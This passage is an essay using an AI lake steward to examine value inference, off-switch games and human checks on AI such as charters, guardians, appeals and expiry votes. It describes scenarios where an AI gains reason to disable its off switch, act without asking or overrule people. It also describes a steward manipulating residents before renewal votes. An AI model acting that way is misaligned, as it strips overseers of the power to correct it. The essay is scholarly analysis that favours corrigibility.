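The functional and homeostatic accounts of a system's good are assumptions of this kind. The homeostatic proposal and the organisational theory of function are both close to the assumption in the second row, while a restorer who takes the lake's past as the reference makes a different one. One of these assumptions may be right, but the steward has to adopt it before the measurements can be evidence for or against anything, and more measurements of the same lake will not confirm it.

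The numbers are invented, and a real steward would consider far more than two standards. A sceptic might point out that interpreting people requires an assumption too. The steward has to assume that a resident who objects to a plan probably doesn't want it, and it could apply the same formula with the same 0.9 and 0.1.

### What behaviour can show about a goal

The sceptic is right about this. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) imagined a machine that is given a full description of what a person would do in every possible situation, and asked whether it could infer what she wants. They model her as a reward function, which scores what happens, and a "planner", which turns those scores into behaviour and contains all her skill, biases and mistakes. The machine is given only the behaviour that the two produce together,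 and has to infer how much comes from each.

A machine can't infer what a person wants from her behaviour without further assumptions, because any behaviour is compatible with any reward function, given a suitable planner (a rule for turning goals into actions). Someone who eats cake every day may love cake and be good at getting it, hate cake and reliably choose what she hates, or want nothing and eat it out of habit. All three descriptions predict the same behaviour, so watching her for longer would not help a machine that can already predict everything she does. Drawing on an earlier theorem, Armstrong and Mindermann add that however such a machine acts, it may fall short of her real goal by at least half as much as the worst possible course of action would.

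Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists often do, is not enough to identify a person's goal. Reversing both the planner and the reward function gives a description about as simple as the original, so simplicity is no basis for choosing between a goal and its opposite. Absurd descriptions, such as one in which the person wants nothing, are among the simplest of all. The result depends on measuring simplicity in a "reasonable" computer language, and the claim that sensible descriptions are more complex than absurd ones is a conjecture, which they support with mostly qualitative arguments. They conclude that a machine needs "normative assumptions", for example about what counts as a mistake, and they compare this with David Hume's point that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

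The scheme was written for humans, but it also fits the lake. One could describe the turbid lake as seeking murky water and succeeding, as seeking clear water and being very bad at it, or as seeking nothing, and every phosphorus reading would fit all three descriptions.

Looking at how a person reached a decision may help show what she wants. In one example from the literature, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a very strong hand, and she calls his bet instead of folding. She may want his money and think that her cards will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that his cards are even better. The two goals are opposites, but in this hand they lead to the same action. Somebody who could follow her reasoning, and who understood what her thoughts referred to, might find out which goal she had. A steward that examines the inside of the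 lake in great detail will find chemistry and fish, but no step at which the lake compares two outcomes and picks one.

### Why a machine might let people stop it

Objections also matter because they can give a machine a reason to accept correction. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that is considering an action without knowing how good it would be for a human. The robot can act at once and prevent her from stopping it, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait. If it waits, she either lets it go ahead or switches it off, and switching it off is worth 0.

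Suppose the robot estimates a 60 per cent chance that an action is worth 10 to its principal and a 40 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. Waiting for her decision is worth 6, because she will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad. The robot therefore does better by 4 if it leaves its off switch alone, but only because her choice carries information that the robot lacks.

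This advantage disappears if the robot treats her as an ordinary part of its surroundings, with a response unrelated to the action's value. If she let the robot go ahead at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1, less than acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that waiting for a random response, which they compare to lightning, never beats the better of the other two options. A storm that wrecked the steward's nets would stop it from removing the bream, much as a person might by pressing a switch. But the storm would be no evidence that removing them was bad for the lake, so the steward would have gained nothing by waiting for one.

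Human error also weakens the case for deferring to people. If the human in the example gives the wrong answer a fraction *e* of the time, waiting is worth 6 − 10*e*, and the robot should wait only if she errs less than 40 per cent of the time. If the robot becomes 99 per cent sure that the action is good, it should wait only if she errs less than 1 per cent of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the robot in their game can learn about the goal only from the person at the switch. A robot with other sources might have a reason to disable the switch, learn what it can and then decide for itself.

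The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting files and knows which version of an operating system the code suits, but only the user knows which version she has. Always asking her gives an average payoff of 1. Asking only when the code is for the newer version, and otherwise running it without asking, raises the average to 1.75, because code for the older version does little harm on the wrong system. Even when the user is perfectly rational, the assistant's best strategy is sometimes to act without asking her.

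They also prove that if a human's observations add nothing to what the AI already knows, there is a best strategy in which the AI never waits for her. An AI steward with sensors in every bay may well know everything the residents know about the lake. If it acts for the lake alone, and takes the lake's good to depend only on facts about the lake, the residents have nothing to tell it and it has no reason to wait for them. If it acts for the residents, they know what they want, which its sensors can't detect. On this model, treating the lake as the principal removes the steward's reason to let anyone correct it, even though it may sound humbler than treating people as the principals.

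### Do the facts rule out enough?

Some interpretations of what is good for the lake are much worse than others, and evidence can reveal the bad ones. A steward might claim to be restoring the lake's natural condition when old seeds in the mud show that the lake used to be quite different. It might blame the bream for a problem caused by a leaking sewer. It might aim for trout in water that is now too warm for them. Anyone with the right instruments can point out these mistakes, whatever they want from the lake.

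Inferring a person's goals also works partly by elimination. Skalse and Abate (2024) explain in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that, given a model of how behaviour relates to goals, a person's behaviour is usually consistent with several possible goals. They also work out how far her behaviour can depart from the model before a machine draws faulty conclusions about her goals. A lake has no goal for the machine to get wrong. Facts can rule out a standard for the lake only if the standard includes a factual claim, such as what the lake used to be like, and "turbid water is better" includes no such claim. Everyone would reject draining the lake, but that is because nobody proposes a standard that allows it, which is a fact about the people who propose standards.

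This reply therefore restores a check on the steward's factual claims but doesn't restore a will, and it gives power to whoever can measure the lake. O'Neill (2001), in *Representing people, representing nature, representing the world*, notes that people who speak for nonhumans have to rely on "epistemic claims, coupled with care". The political theorist Brown, in *Speaking for Nature*, warns that representatives who believe they are merely passing on nature's objective interests are likely to become technocrats who try to shut down debate. He mentions critics who find the question of who speaks for nature "profoundly authoritarian", because it lets people with special knowledge dominate decisions. He expects other humans to resist and the dispute to become entrenched, since anyone who claims to represent an objective interest sees compromise as failure. An AI that controlled the only sensors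 in the lake would be harder to resist than a human expert, because nobody could check its readings.

Brown borrows a scheme from the political theorist Michael Saward, who distinguishes five elements in any claim to represent something. In the lake example, a software company (the maker of the claim) presents its AI (the representative) to the residents (the audience) as standing for the lake's need for clear water (the object). The fifth element is the actual lake, which Saward calls the referent. Facts about the referent limit what the company can plausibly say the lake needs. But the lake can be clear or murky, and the company still has to portray it as a client that needs to be clear.

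### Parents, doctors and imperfect adults

Parents act for babies and doctors act for unconscious patients, and people don't usually accuse them of replacing anyone's will. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child could not tell whether it was driving badly. They add that the same reasoning would not apply to an adult with a physical disability, who could still judge the car's driving.

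The toddler's parents can still complain to the manufacturer, and a court can intervene if they neglect her. The toddler also gives her parents feedback by crying when she is hurt, and in twenty years she may tell them they were wrong. A doctor who applies the best-interests test can likewise see whether a patient is in pain. Other people's checks stand in for the child's will until she grows up. The lake will never form an opinion, and its steward can't use its pain as a guide, so only the checks by other people can apply. Without them, the comparison mostly benefits the steward, which could present itself as a parent and dismiss residents who reach for the switch as children.

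Adults are also far from perfect agents. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which people's offers for goods depended on an irrelevant number, the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A helper who wants to know how much someone values the chocolate has to decide which offer to believe. People can change their minds about what counts as a rational choice when someone argues with them. Tan and colleagues describe preferences as constructed from reasons and values, so a helper who asks what someone prefers may be helping to construct the answer. If a helper can't avoid interpretation even with adults, perhaps people and lakes differ only in degree.

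We can use the Bayesian illustration to express this as a scale. An angry letter from a thoughtful resident might be nine times as likely if she prefers murky water as if she prefers clear, which would raise the steward's belief that she prefers it murky from 0.4 to 0.86. A mumbled remark from someone half asleep might be only twice as likely, which would raise it to 0.57. The lake's return to turbidity is equally likely under either standard, so it leaves the steward's belief about the lake at 0.4. Even if the difference is one of degree, the lake is at the bottom of the scale and most people are some way above it.

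People's objections can carry authority as well as provide evidence. A resident who owns her garden can tell a gardening robot to stop, and it ought to stop even if it has good reason to think she is mistaken. The off-switch game leaves out this authority because it treats her objection only as evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann use a similar model to reach the disturbing conclusion that a robot doing its best to satisfy people's preferences "would take control away from an irrational human". They admit that their mathematics does not yet capture ideas such as self-determination. It is therefore risky to defend the lake's steward by saying that humans are hard to interpret too. The comparison doesn't give the lake a will or put a check on its steward, and it gives a confident machine a reason to overrule people.

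### Making people the principals

A better reply is to give the steward human principals instead of looking for the lake's will. In *Part I* of *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes observed that a church, a hospital or a bridge can have a representative, such as a rector, master or overseer, although it cannot appoint one. Its owners or governors give the representative the authority to see to its maintenance. Hobbes called this representation "by fiction", and Brown thinks it suggests a democratic way to represent nonhumans, since other humans can judge claims that nonhumans can't judge for themselves. An AI steward appointed in this way would look after the lake but answer to people, so it would again have preferences to learn about. But these would be the preferences of the lake's owners or governors, who may not include an angler who rents a boat there.

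A charter can record that will. The residents might vote for water that is clear to a depth of two metres in August, with plants on a third of the bottom and some bream left in the lake. If the steward achieves only one metre, it has failed by a standard it did not choose. Deciding who may vote is harder. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, asks who has the right to choose the principles for an AI when people disagree about morality, and argues that the main task is to find principles through a fair process, not to discover the true ones. He also warns against learning values only from what people already do, because people could be mistaken. The lake's neighbours may have spread too much fertiliser for years without wanting a murky lake. A charter restores the will of the people who agreed to it, but it also gives power to its drafters, whose terms may still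 govern the lake long after they have moved away. If they write only that the lake should be in "good condition", they give most of that power back to the steward.

Because no charter covers everything, the residents might also appoint a human guardian who can instruct the steward and switch it off, and whom they can dismiss. This restores a will that can respond to events. It also gives power to the guardian and to whoever controls the appointment, which might be the residents or a developer who owns half the shore. The steward may have little reason of its own to wait for a guardian who knows less about the lake than it does. Giving the guardian more information may not help, since Garber and colleagues found cases in which a better-informed human leads the AI to defer less often. It seems safer to design the steward to obey the switch than to rely on its judging the guardian useful. *Core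 Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) attempts this by giving an assistant a small set of specified goals, and argues that they guarantee it will accept correction in an adapted version of Garber's game. The paper defines a working switch as one that would leave the assistant off if the assistant waited and was then ordered to stop. If such a design works outside the model, it protects the guardian's power to stop the steward, even when the guardian uses that power badly.

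Rival AI stewards could check each other without a powerful guardian. One might argue for the swimmers and another for the anglers, and each would have a reason to find mistakes in the other's predictions. They might agree that removing the bream has a 70 per cent chance of clearing the water and still disagree about whether to do it, which would show the residents that the predictions alone don't settle the question. But two stewards from the same company may share the same assumptions. If both start with a probability of 0.4 that turbid water is good for the lake, and both assume that systems seek what they return to, both will reach 0.86, and their agreement will add no evidence. Rivalry also gives power to whoever judges between the stewards, and to the side that can pay for the better AI.

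Residents could also have a right to appeal to a court or an independent panel. The steward would have to publish its reasons, and the panel could overturn a decision that broke the charter. Without a charter, the panel's members would simply replace the machine as interpreters of the lake. The political theorist Kerry Whiteside has proposed deliberative bodies with the authority to make legislatures revise or withdraw environmentally harmful plans. Brown objects that Whiteside does not explain what would make such bodies democratically legitimate, and the same question would arise for a lake panel. Appeals also favour people with time, money and a legal right to complain. The steward would therefore have to interpret silence carefully. In the off-switch game, a human who lets the robot continue shows that she approves, but the game assumes that objecting is no burden to her. A resident who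 would need to hire a lawyer to object may stay silent about a plan she hates.

An expiry date works even if nobody complains. Suppose the steward's authority ends after five years unless two thirds of the residents vote to renew it. The people who want to keep it then have to make their case, and those who have moved to the lake since the last vote get a say. But the steward can still act on a bad interpretation for five years between votes, and some of what it does may be irreversible. The vote restores the residents' will, at least on whether to keep the steward. It also lets just over a third of the residents end the arrangement, which benefits anyone who would do better without a steward.

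A steward could weaken all of these checks by influencing the people who apply them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a system can show people manipulative advertisements and then naively conclude from their purchases that they really like the product. A lake steward could do much the same by sending residents photographs of sparkling water for five years and then asking whether they want to keep the lake clear. The charter could forbid the steward to campaign and require somebody else to brief the residents before each vote, perhaps a person the swimmers and anglers choose together.
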